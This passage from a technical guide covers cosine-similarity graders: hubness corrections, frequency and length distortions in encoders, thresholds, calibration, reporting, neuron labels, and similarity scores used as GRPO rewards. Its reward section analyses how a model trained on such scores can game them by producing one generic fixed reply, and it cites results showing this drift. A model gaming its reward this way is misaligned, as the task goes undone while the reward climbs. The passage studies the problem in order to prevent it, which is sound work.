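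Suppose a query has an average of 0.50, a hub has an average of 0.65, and the right answer has an average of 0.45. The query has a cosine of 0.70 with the hub and 0.66 with the right answer.

- Hub: 2 × 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.65 = 0.25
- Right answer: 2 × 0.66 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.37

Plain cosine ranks the hub first, and CSLS ranks the right answer first. The query's own average does not affect this order, because it is the same in both lines, but it does matter when one threshold applies to many queries. A pair passes a CSLS threshold t when

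cos(x, y) ≥ (t + r(x) + r(y)) / 2

CSLS in effect gives each pair its own cosine threshold. With t = 0.30, that threshold is 0.725 for the hub, which fails, and 0.625 for the right answer, which passes.

Conneau and colleagues tested CSLS on word translation. They used a dictionary to align the word vectors of two languages, then searched 200,000 words for each word's translation. CSLS raised the share of correct first choices in all 12 tests, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. Accuracy in matching Italian sentences to their English translations rose much more, from 53.5% to 69.5%. CSLS is still used with newer models. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied it with ten neighbours and also found more correct first choices than with plain cosine.

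A grader that scores single pairs can also use CSLS, but it needs a bank of other texts to calculate the averages. If ten or more answers in the bank are "Canberra", the reference "Canberra" has an average similarity of 1, and CSLS penalises every correct answer for being common. Answers to other questions in the same subject would make a safer bank.

*MINER* summarises several alternatives. The inverted softmax converts similarities into probabilities, but needs a setting tuned on separate data. Mutual proximity estimates the probability that two items are each close to the other. Querybank normalisation rescales each score using a bank of sample queries.

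Another method, the contextual dissimilarity measure, divides the distance between two items, x and y, by √(m(x) × m(y)), where m is an item's average distance from its nearest neighbours. A hub has a small m, so its distances grow relative to those of other items. In the CSLS example, suppose each item's neighbours all have the same cosine with it. For vectors of length one, the hub is 0.775 from the query and the right answer is 0.825. Dividing each distance by the square root of that candidate's m gives 0.847 and 0.805, so the right answer is again closer. The query's own m is left out here because it would change both numbers by the same factor. The full method repeats the division until every item has the same average distance from its neighbours.

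Salvy and colleagues compared such corrections on their image and music data. The table gives averages for six of the eight options.

| Correction | k-occurrence of the top 1%, relative to the average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Rescaling to length one | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity | 4.5 | 8% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| Contextual dissimilarity, applied once | 3.1 | 3% |
| Contextual dissimilarity, repeated | 1.7 | 0% |

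Rescaling vectors to length one, which makes distance equivalent to cosine, removed only part of the problem. Repeating the contextual correction did best in all 17 combinations. But the table measures how evenly neighbours are distributed, not whether they are the right ones. Salvy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such corrections make nearest-neighbour classification more accurate, but a builder should still test the choice on labelled answers.

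### Word frequency in static vectors

Rare words appear in few training contexts, so their static vectors are less reliable. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work reporting that rare words have less dependable neighbours, and smaller dot products that vary more. A grader built on static vectors could therefore grade a rare word differently after the vectors are retrained, even with the same text and settings.

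Frequency may also explain part of what looks like a hub effect. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) tested whether words keep their neighbours when PCA shortens their vectors. For static word vectors, hubness predicted the result at first, but the association almost vanished once the study controlled for the word's frequency and how crowded its surroundings were. A builder who suspects that hubs cause errors should check both factors first.

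### Frequent words in BERT

BERT gives each use of a word its own vector, so a word corresponds to a cloud of points. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a word's frequency affects the cosines between its vectors. Their first dataset, WiC, pairs sentences that use the same word. Experts labelled the word's meanings in each pair as the same, as in "avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball", or different, as when someone carries camping gear and sound carries over water.

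The study analysed pairs with the same meaning separately from pairs with different meanings, so differences between the two groups could not explain the result. It also controlled for a word's number of senses, whether it is a noun or a verb, and whether it has the same form in both sentences. Each doubling of a word's frequency still lowered the cosine by 0.010 for same-meaning pairs and 0.013 for different-meaning pairs. For a word about 1,000 times as common (ten doublings), the drops are 0.10 and 0.13.

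Zhou and colleagues then used the cosines to judge whether each pair had the same meaning, with a threshold of 0.8 tuned on training data. This method was right 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also sorted the pairs by word frequency into ten equal bands. In the band with the most common words, people judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% passed the threshold, so at least 29% of the pairs in that band were wrongly rejected.

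The study's second dataset has human similarity ratings from 1 to 10 and includes pairs of different words. For these pairs, each doubling of the average frequency lowered the cosine by 0.008 after the study controlled for the human ratings. For two uses of the same word, the drop was 0.018, or 0.016 after the study also controlled for the number of senses.

Word frequency has a clear effect, but it explains only a small part of cosine's errors. When Zhou and colleagues predicted the human ratings from the cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same, adding frequency raised the share of variance explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. The effect is greatest for very common words, and a random sample of pairs may contain too few of them to affect the average.

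An earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), has examples of errors in both directions. With BERT's cosines converted to the scale of the human ratings, "alcohol" and "chemistry" scored 5.8, although people rated them 3.6. "Eliminate" and "out" scored 0.76, although people rated them 4.4. The first pair has one of the smallest clouds in the dataset and the second has one of the largest.

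### The two-dimensional argument

Both papers attribute the error to the size of these clouds. In the 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Words with more senses also have larger clouds, but frequency still helped predict the radius when the study controlled for the number of senses.

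They then show in two dimensions how a larger cloud can lower cosines. Cosine depends only on direction, so what matters is how wide the ball looks from the origin. A ball of radius r whose centre is at distance c covers an angle of

2 × arcsin(r / c)

Suppose the vector for another word points along the edge of this ball, and two words count as similar when their cosine is at least 0.95, which means an angle of at most 18.2°. If r = 2 and c = 10, the ball covers 23.1°, so 79% of that range counts as similar. If r = 4 and c is still 10, the ball covers 47.2°, and the same 18.2° is only 39% of the range.

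The geometric argument depends on the other word staying at the edge of the ball as the ball grows, and on the points filling both balls in the same way. Zhou and colleagues add that it doesn't explain why two uses of the same common word have lower cosines, which depends on where the points lie inside the ball. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, also object that it doesn't extend to the hundreds of dimensions in real models. The measurements support the link between frequency and cosine, but the geometric explanation is still a conjecture.

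### A proposed fix

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues propose dividing the cosine by a discount for each word:

discounted score = cos(x, y) / (α(x) × α(y))

For ordinary words, α = 1 + 0.00427 × (4.821 − log frequency). Very common function words, such as "the", have their own constants. If both uses are of a word with log frequency 14, α is 0.961 and a cosine of 0.52 becomes 0.563, which passes the study's threshold of 0.545.

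On WiC pairs not used to choose the constants, the share of same-meaning pairs that passed rose from 75% to 84%, but the share of passing pairs that had the same meaning fell from 64% to 61%. Lowering the threshold would probably also let more pairs through and reduce accuracy, so these figures do not show how much the frequency discount helped. The discount also roughly halved the decline in scores with frequency, which is better evidence that it helped.

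The reasoning behind the discount is less convincing. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues observe that common words have longer average vectors in BERT, and suggest that dividing by these lengths makes the cosine too small. But the cosine between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. The discount is best seen as an adjustment fitted to the data. It can also produce scores above 1. For example, an exact match for the word in the example above would score 1.08.

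### Whether current encoders have the problem

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues point out that their study and the 2022 one tested only BERT, an older model, and only in English. The 2021 paper also found related distortions in multilingual BERT. None of these studies tested a modern sentence encoder, so the size of the effect in those encoders is unknown. Contrastive training could have reduced it by bringing paraphrases together, but that would need to be measured.

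Surface properties such as text length can still affect cosine similarity, depending on the encoder. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut 20,000 online comments to lengths between 10 and 150 words and measured how similar they were to each other at each length. From the shortest length to the longest, similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a sentence encoder. With mpnet, another sentence encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

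The study also connects length with hubs. In DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments were closer to the mean direction, and this closeness had correlations of 0.52 and 0.60 with log length. A long candidate answer might therefore gain some similarity to every reference just by being long. A builder can test for this by sorting answers by length, as with frequency.

### Common and rare answers under one threshold

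If an encoder behaves like BERT, a single threshold will be too strict for common answers and too lenient for rare ones. The table uses a threshold of 0.80 and applies the score drops from the WiC study to a rare word and to one about 1,000 times as common. The rare word's starting scores are invented.

| Pair | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.85, pass | 0.75, fail |
| Different meaning | 0.82, pass | 0.69, fail |

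The grader judges half the pairs in each column correctly, but it accepts a wrong match for the rare word and rejects a right one for the common word. No single threshold would work for both words, though 0.84 would work for the rare one and 0.72 for the common one.

This could affect place names. Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that BERT's vectors for African and South American countries were less distinct from one another than those for European and North American countries. The clouds for African country names had an average radius 85% of that for North American ones, compared with 92% for European names. A geography quiz grader that uses BERT might therefore accept one African country for another more often than one European country for another. This is a prediction, since the paper measured only the vectors, but it is easy to test.

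A frequency-band check shows whether a grader has the problem:

1. Find the frequency of each reference answer in a large body of text. Zhou and colleagues used Wikipedia and a collection of books to approximate BERT's training data. For a phrase, use the count of the whole phrase or of its rarest word, and apply the same rule throughout.
2. Sort the labelled test pairs by frequency and divide them into bands of equal size. Ten bands suit several thousand pairs, but three to five are enough for a few hundred.
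3. Check that each band has a similar mix of relations. If the rare band has more misspellings or negations, they could cause a difference that looks like an effect of frequency.
4. In each band, compare the share of pairs that people passed with the share that the grader passed. A gap of 54% to 25%, as in BERT's top band, is a clear warning. With only 50 pairs in a band, a pass rate of 25% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could be chance.
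5. Calculate false acceptances and false rejections separately for each band, because equal pass rates can hide errors that cancel out. If people and the grader each pass 50 of 100 pairs but agree on only 40 of those, the grader has made 20 errors.
6. If the error rates differ clearly between bands, try another encoder first. Separate thresholds for common and rare answers are another option, provided that each band has enough labelled pairs to set one and others to test it.

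## Setting the threshold and reporting the score

A threshold that suits one encoder can be useless for another. Tacheny applied a threshold of 0.8 to the same 1,379 sentence pairs in six encoders. With one encoder 17.5% of the pairs passed, and with another 84.5% did. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the encoder, between 29.0% and 73.4% of the pairs that passed also had a human rating that high. A builder who changes encoders therefore has to set the threshold again.

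### Subtracting the baseline

The simplest adjustment is the rescaling from the section on anisotropy, (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the cosine and b is the random-pair baseline. With the baselines Parupudi measured, a rescaled threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a raw cosine of 0.51 for all-mpnet-base and 0.85 for E5-large.

The baseline is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the scores of unrelated pairs vary. Suppose two spaces both have a baseline of 0, but the standard deviation for unrelated pairs is 0.05 in one and 0.20 in the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.3 rejects practically every unrelated pair in the first space but accepts about 7% of them in the second. A builder should record the standard deviation as well as the average.

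### Choosing the cut-off

Unrelated answers are usually easy to reject, so the cut-off should come from labelled near-misses. The scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Score against "Canberra" | Right verdict in a quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, ACT | 0.94 | pass |
| not Canberra | 0.91 | fail |
| the city of Canberra | 0.88 | pass |
| Sydney | 0.83 | fail |
| Canbera | 0.79 | pass |
| Parliament House | 0.71 | fail |

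No threshold classifies all six answers correctly. A cut-off of 0.93 rejects two correct answers, 0.75 accepts two wrong ones, and 0.85 makes one error of each kind. Each makes two errors, so the choice depends on which kind is worse. If accepting a wrong answer counts three times as much as rejecting a correct one, the weighted error totals are 2 for 0.93, 4 for 0.85 and 6 for 0.75. With the weights reversed, the totals are 6, 4 and 2.

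For a larger test set, the builder can add costs to the earlier estimate of the overall error rate, which gives the expected cost of each possible threshold t:

cost(t) = Σ pᵣ × eᵣ(t) × cᵣ

For each relation r, pᵣ is its expected share of real answers, eᵣ(t) is the grader's error rate on those answers at threshold t, and cᵣ is the penalty for one error. The builder picks the threshold with the lowest expected penalty, then measures the error rates on answers not used to choose it.

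Two thresholds can work better than one if a slower judge is available. In the example, the grader could pass everything above 0.93, fail everything below 0.75 and send the four answers in between to a person. This would give six correct verdicts if the person made no mistakes.

### Calibrating the score

A calibrator converts a raw score into the average human rating of pairs with that score. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits the best function that never decreases. It sorts the labelled pairs by cosine and, wherever the human ratings fall, averages neighbouring ratings until none do. Suppose pairs with cosines of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have ratings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle two ratings are out of order, so both become 0.4, and the calibrated scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9.

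Another option is an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which has only two numbers to fit:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Here a and b are the fitted numbers, and b is not the baseline. The sigmoid needs fewer labelled pairs than isotonic regression and creates no ties, but its output cannot reach 1. In Tacheny's tests, no pair scored as high as 0.9 after this calibration, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

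Tacheny fitted calibrators to 5,749 rated pairs and tested them on new ones. After grouping pairs with similar scores, Tacheny measured the average gap between an encoder's scores and the human ratings. For the encoder E5-base, the gap fell from 0.354 to less than 0.02. With a calibrated threshold of 0.8, between 78.9% and 85.9% of the accepted pairs had human ratings of at least 0.8, across all six encoders and three types of calibrator.

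Calibration also removes most of the apparent difference between similarity measures. For each encoder and dataset, Parupudi calculated the mean squared error of nineteen measures on unit-length vectors, then the standard deviation of those errors. This spread averaged 0.052 before calibration and 0.0025 after Parupudi fitted a single isotonic calibrator on held-out data. It shrank for every encoder, whether or not a few dimensions dominated the encoder's space. Builders therefore have little reason to prefer a measure just because its raw scores are closer to human ratings.

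The calibrated values depend on what people were rating. When Tacheny applied the same calibrators to two other datasets, the calibrated scores were too low for all six encoders. For all-mpnet-base, calibration raised the average gap on one of these datasets from 0.041 to about 0.11. Tacheny suggests this happened because people rated similarity in the first dataset and relatedness in the other two, but the sentences differed too, so the cause is uncertain.

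For a grader, the best calibration data are pass and fail verdicts on real answers. The calibrated score then estimates what share of answers at a given cosine are correct. This share changes with the mix of answers. If 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones have cosines near 0.9, the calibrated score there is 0.75. If these wrong answers later become three times as common, the true share falls to 0.5, but the outdated calibrator still gives 0.75.

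### Why calibration cannot correct the order

In the Canberra example, "not Canberra" scores 0.91 and "the city of Canberra" scores 0.88. An increasing function can widen or narrow the gap between them, and isotonic regression can reduce it to zero, but neither can make the right answer score higher. Any threshold that accepts "the city of Canberra" will also accept "not Canberra".

A function that sometimes decreases could reverse the order of the two answers, but it would still give the same score to every answer with the same cosine. If it lowered the score for cosines near 0.91 because many negations fall there, correct answers near 0.91 would lose credit too. Separating the two answers requires information from another source, such as a better encoder or a model that reads both texts together.

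Encoders order sentence pairs differently often enough for this to matter. Tacheny found that two encoders ranked two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, depending on the encoders. In each of these cases, at most one encoder can match the human order. Calibration reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08, but these differences in order kept it from reaching zero.

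### Labels for neurons

Researchers who label neurons, here meaning single units of an image-recognition network, face all of these problems. Most neurons have no official name to compare a label with, but those in the last layer do, because each one stands for a class of image, such as "sea lion".

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compares three labelling methods on the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection compares a neuron's responses with the objects that people have marked in images. MILAN writes a caption for the images that activate the neuron most. The paper's own method, also called CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to score how well each word on a list fits each image, then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses.

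Oikarinen and Weng calculated the cosine between each label and the true class name in two spaces, those of CLIP's text encoder and all-mpnet-base (mpnet). The table gives the averages.

| Source of the labels | CLIP's space | mpnet's space |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| CLIP-Dissect, with Network Dissection's concept list | 0.739 | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 3,000 words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
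| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect, the true class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

MILAN is ahead of Network Dissection by 0.015 in CLIP's space and behind it by 0.016 in mpnet's. The two versions of CLIP-Dissect with the smallest word lists also switch order between the two spaces. These gaps are small, and the published table has no error bars. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if the difference between two methods varied from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.3/√1000, or 0.009. A gap of 0.016 could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same gap would be five standard errors and almost certainly real.

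The reversal could also occur even if both spaces ranked every label identically, because averages depend on the scale as well as the order. Suppose method A's two labels score 0.90 and 0.50, and method B's both score 0.72, so B has the higher average, 0.72 to 0.70. If a second space turns 0.90, 0.72 and 0.50 into 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, the order is the same but A now has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.30. An increasing but curved calibrator can reverse the averages in the same way, whereas subtracting a baseline preserves their order because it changes every score by the same linear formula. It is safer to compare the share of neurons for which each method's label is closer to the true name, because that share depends only on the order.

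The same threshold gives opposite results in the two spaces. With a cut-off of 0.6, the averages for Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect (with 20,000 words) all pass in CLIP's space and fail in mpnet's. The labels are the same in both spaces, so the difference comes only from the encoder.

CLIP's space is also not an independent measure, because CLIP helped choose some of the labels scored in it. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two concepts well, a method that uses it might choose the wrong label and still score highly. The mpnet column is therefore better evidence, and CLIP-Dissect leads there by a wider margin. CLIP-Dissect also had more exact matches on a network trained to recognise places. It gave the exact class name for 58% of the 267 neurons whose name was on the list, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect's lead is well supported, but the order of the other two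 methods is unsettled.

However, closeness and exact accuracy can rank methods differently. Oikarinen and Weng compared two formulas for choosing a label, WPMI and SoftWPMI. On one set of images, WPMI had slightly higher average closeness in mpnet's space (0.530 to 0.526), but it named only 87% of the neurons exactly, compared with 95% for SoftWPMI. The closeness test used a list of 20,000 words and the accuracy test used the class names, so the choice of word list may explain part of the difference.

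### Newer ways to check labels

More recent work still chooses labels by nearness but tests them differently. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, convert the images that most activate a neuron into vectors, using a model such as CLIP, and average them. The neuron gets the label with the most similar vector, or no label if the similarity is below a threshold. SemanticLens also subtracts the neuron's similarity to a "null" vector, for example one made from a text template with no concept filled in. This similarity acts as a separate baseline for each neuron. Because it is the same for every label, subtracting it can change whether a label passes the threshold but not which label is nearest.

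*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) extends SemanticLens to handle associated concepts. A neuron that responds to spiderwebs may get the label "spider" because the two often appear together. The method finds images that resemble the activating ones but activate the neuron only weakly, and reduces the influence of whatever the two groups share.

They use an image generator to make pictures from the label, then measure how strongly the neuron responds to them and how well its responses separate them from random pictures. They also test whether the neuron responds more to real images that SigLIP, a second image-and-text encoder, scores as closer to the label. Neither check needs a reference name, so both work for neurons that don't have one. The SigLIP test also uses a different encoder from the one that chose the label.

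Random pictures may still make the test too easy. If the generator often draws webs around spiders, a spiderweb neuron would respond to pictures made from the label "spider" and easily separate them from random scenes. Pictures of spiders without webs would be a harder test.

Language models can judge labels too, and their instructions determine which relations count. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model that represents named concepts internally, and had another model score the concepts from 1 to 5. In one test, the judge saw a concept's name and the words most strongly linked to it inside the model. It was instructed to treat related terms as relevant, so "paperback" and "Penguin" supported the concept "academic publishers". In another test, the judge decided whether a passage was about a concept, and was instructed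 to give the lowest score to passages that merely used related vocabulary.

Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, but a 4 means different things in the two tests. Madsen and colleagues set the second test's pass mark at 2, which the instructions describe as a weak or tangential connection, because they wanted to miss as few concepts as possible. When they checked the concepts assigned to 2.93 million passages, 98.0% of the ratings passed. The average rating was 3.50, so a pass mark of 4 would have given a much lower pass rate.

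Madsen and colleagues also ran a human study that deliberately included near-misses. Raters scored several possible names for a list of words without knowing where the names came from. Each set contained one machine-written name, two written by people, and two wrong names taken from neighbouring concepts.

### Concept vectors without nearness

Some representation spaces contain no information about which concepts are similar. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) translates a language model's internal state into a combination of concept vectors from a fixed list, the codebook. Each of the codebook's 2,996 concepts has a random vector with 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1. The cosine of two such vectors has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Bronzini and colleagues measured an average of 0 ± 0.02. In this codebook, "krone" is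 no closer to "peso", another currency, than to "queen".

In Bronzini and colleagues' main test, a language model reads an unfinished analogy, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", and the probe checks the model's internal state for "peso". A concept counts as detected if its cosine is at least 0.1, which is about six standard deviations above the average for random vectors. Only the exact target counts as a success, so a near-miss such as "krone" gets no credit. The target ranked first 83% of the time, averaged over six language models. For two rival methods that produce pieces of words, the researchers accepted part of the target's spelling, such as "pes" for "peso", but still gave no credit for related meaning.

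A second experiment, on question answering, does give credit for related concepts. It measures the cosine between the "concept embeddings" of the detected concepts and those of the question or the answer. Bronzini and colleagues do not name the space these embeddings come from when they describe the measure. Two different concepts would score about 0 in the codebook, but "hydrogen" and "water" might be fairly close in a space of static word vectors. They report that when Llama 3.1 answered wrongly, the detected concepts' similarity to the question fell by 8.0% as the model wrote the answer. Without knowing the space, a reader cannot tell what kinds of relation between concepts that figure reflects.

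The same study shows that a baseline has to come from the same comparison as the score. Random concepts have a cosine of 0, but the probe's predictions reached 0.50 even when Bronzini and colleagues scrambled its input. Those predictions were almost constant and matched the target on 75% of the entries, which for vectors of 1s and −1s gives a cosine of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. With real input from Llama 3.1, the cosine was 0.89, which becomes 0.78 after subtracting the baseline and rescaling. In the question-answering experiment, the cosine was 0.53 and the baseline 0.24, so the rescaled score is 0.38.

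### What to report

Anyone who publishes a nearness score should give readers enough information to interpret and repeat it:

- The encoder's exact name and version, along with its pooling and any instruction. Two of the encoders that Tacheny tested have "mpnet" in their names, and at a threshold of 0.8 one accepted 17.5% of the pairs and the other 26.1%.
- The similarity measure and any correction to the vectors, such as centring or whitening.
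- The baseline and its spread, measured on the same kind of text as the answers. For a model that predicts vectors, the result with scrambled input is also useful.
- The threshold, the labelled answers used to choose it, and the error rate for each relation on a separate set. If the scores are calibrated, the report should also describe the human judgments behind the calibrator.
- The margin of error for any comparison between systems. One way to estimate it is to draw a new sample of the same size from the test questions, with repeats allowed, recalculate the difference, and do this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a range.
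- The results in a second space, with its own baseline and threshold. The second encoder should have different training data and should have played no part in producing or choosing the answers.

If two systems rank in opposite orders in the two spaces, the scores do not establish which system is better. People should then read a sample of the answers that count as correct in only one of the spaces.

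## Using nearness as a training reward

Using scores as a training reward, rather than only reporting them, changes the answers a model writes. If a representation space gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, training on those scores makes the model write more answers of that kind.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
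2. A program scores each answer, in this case by its similarity to a reference.
3. The program compares each score with the group's average.
4. Training makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Many versions also include a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

### The group-normalised advantage

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, give the formula for the third step:

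Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Aᵢ is the answer's group-normalised advantage. Its sign determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

Suppose four answers score 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The average is 0.565 and the standard deviation is 0.0403, so the advantages are 1.36, 0.37, −0.37 and −1.36. In the space with a shared offset from the section on anisotropy, where every cosine s became (s + 9)/10, the same answers score 0.962, 0.958, 0.955 and 0.951. Their distances from the average and their standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantages are the same. In general, replacing every reward r with a + cr, for any positive c, changes the average to a + cr̄ and the standard deviation to cσ, so a and c cancel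 and the advantages stay the same.

A shared offset is therefore harmless here, though it would make a fixed threshold useless. But tiny differences count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.9012, 0.9008, 0.9005 and 0.9001 give the same four advantages as scores spaced a hundred times further apart. If all four answers are correct and differ only in punctuation, training still favors some over others as strongly as if the differences mattered. Random differences slow learning but largely cancel over many questions, while systematic ones, such as a slightly higher score for longer answers, add up. With only two answers per group, any gap between the scores, however small, gives advantages of 1 and −1.

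Normalising the scores, like calibrating them, doesn't change the order of the answers. Four of the invented scores from the previous section were 0.94 for "Canberra, ACT", 0.91 for "not Canberra", 0.88 for "the city of Canberra" and 0.83 for "Sydney". Normalising these four gives advantages of 1.23, 0.49, −0.25 and −1.48. Training would therefore make "not Canberra" more likely and "the city of Canberra", which is correct, less likely.

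Three common adjustments make the offset and scale matter again:

- A cut-off. If scores of at least 0.6 earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the first group of four gets 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the space with the offset, all four get 1. The standard deviation is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.
- A second reward. Suppose the last answer earns a bonus of 0.05 for its format. Its total in the first space is 0.56, which puts it third. In the second space it is 1.001, which puts it first.
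- A curve. Squaring the scores widens the gaps between high scores more than the gaps between low ones. Over a range as narrow as 0.951 to 0.962 it makes almost no difference.

A builder who wants any of these should rescale the scores for the particular encoder first.

### What a fixed reply can earn

A model could also raise its reward by ignoring the question and always writing the same reply. For vectors of length one, there is a simple limit on how well this can work. Let c be the vector of the fixed reply and μ the average of the reference vectors. The reply's average cosine with the references is

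average of c·rᵢ = c·μ ≤ ‖μ‖,

where rᵢ now stands for a reference vector. The two sides are equal when c points in the same direction as μ. The random-pair baseline b, the average cosine of unrelated items, is about ‖μ‖² for a large collection. The best fixed vector therefore earns √b. A baseline of 0.25 allows 0.5, and a baseline of 0.81 allows 0.9.

With the baselines that Parupudi measured, the limit is 0.13 for all-mpnet-base and 0.83 for E5-large. But for a reward, b should come from the reference answers. These often share a subject and a format, so they are probably more alike than random sentences are, and the limit will usually be higher.

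Subtracting the baseline from the scores doesn't remove the incentive. The rescaled limit is

(√b − b) / (1 − b) = √b / (1 + √b),

which is 0.33 for a baseline of 0.25 and 0.47 for a baseline of 0.81. The best fixed vector can thus cover almost half the distance between an unrelated answer and a perfect one.

This limit applies to vectors, and actual text may not reach it. In the example with the shared offset, the baseline is 0.9 and the best vector would score √0.9, or about 0.95. But every text in that example also has a meaning component of length one, so no text lies exactly along the mean. If the meanings of the references point evenly in all directions, any fixed reply averages only 0.9. Hubs, the texts that are near neighbours of many others, are the most likely to come close to the limit.

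Whether a fixed reply earns a higher reward also depends on how good the model's real attempts are. With a baseline of 0.81, a reply that reached the limit would score higher than attempts that average 0.86 but lower than attempts that average 0.93. A fixed reply therefore has the greatest advantage on questions the model answers poorly. Training can reinforce a generic reply only if the model sometimes writes one, but most language models do.

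Centring the vectors by subtracting the mean of the references, then rescaling them to length one, brings the limit close to 0. Unlike rescaling the scores, centring can change how answers rank within a group, so it needs a new test on labelled near-misses. Another option is to subtract a candidate's similarity to a set of stock replies from its reward.

### BERTScore and PrefBERT as rewards

The best evidence on how a poor similarity reward affects answers comes from Li and colleagues. They used GRPO to train two small language models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on about 29,500 questions and instructions that call for long answers. Each group had four answers. They ran the training separately with four rewards:

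- ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the candidate and the reference share in the same order.
- BERTScore matches the words of the two texts by the cosine of their vectors in context.
- GRM-Llama-3B predicts which answers people prefer and does not use a reference.
- PrefBERT reads the reference and the candidate together and predicts a quality rating. It has 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5.

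PrefBERT is a kind of cross-encoder, so its score is not a distance between two vectors. The table gives average ratings after training, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave the ratings in the first two columns. For the last column, four of the researchers rated answers to 150 test prompts without seeing which model wrote them.

| Reward | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
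| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

Training with BERTScore made the smaller model much worse. The share of its answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 38.9% to 6.5%. The larger model's GPT-4 rating fell by only 0.10, and people saw almost no change. Training with PrefBERT improved both models according to GPT-4. People also preferred it, but how much is uncertain because the overall rating of 3.36 is lower than the published ratings for each of the three collections of prompts (3.5 to 3.6). An average cannot be lower than all its parts, so at least one figure must be wrong.

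The results for GRM-Llama-3B show why the human ratings matter. Training with it raised the 3B model's average answer length from 194 to 710 words. GPT-4 rated the trained model highest of the 3B models, but people rated it well below the untrained one.

Li and colleagues found that models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to give generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, the models often wrote a general definition of each technology instead. This looks like the drift expected from the fixed-reply argument, but the finding is qualitative. A direct test would measure how similar the answers to different questions had become.

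Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak, since the average reward rose by only 0.25 with BERTScore and 0.05 with ROUGE-L. That explanation doesn't fit the advantage formula well, because dividing by σ gives a small spread the same weight as a large one. It seems more likely that the rewards ranked the answers within each group badly. BERTScore ranked answers little better than chance in the study by Yotkova and colleagues, and a reward with such a poor ranking produces strong updates that often point the wrong way.

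The references may also be part of the problem. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the references word for word, and GPT-4's ratings fell to 2.57 and 2.59. Some of the references were casual answers from Reddit, so moving an answer closer to them could lower its quality whatever representation space is used. PrefBERT used the same references, but it had learned from human ratings which departures from a reference matter.

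Generic answers also do not prove that a bad space caused them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to narrow a model's outputs, even when several answers are equally valid. To separate the two causes, a builder could retrain the model on the same questions with a different reward and compare the variety of the answers.

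### Threshold-and-rescale for Tibetan

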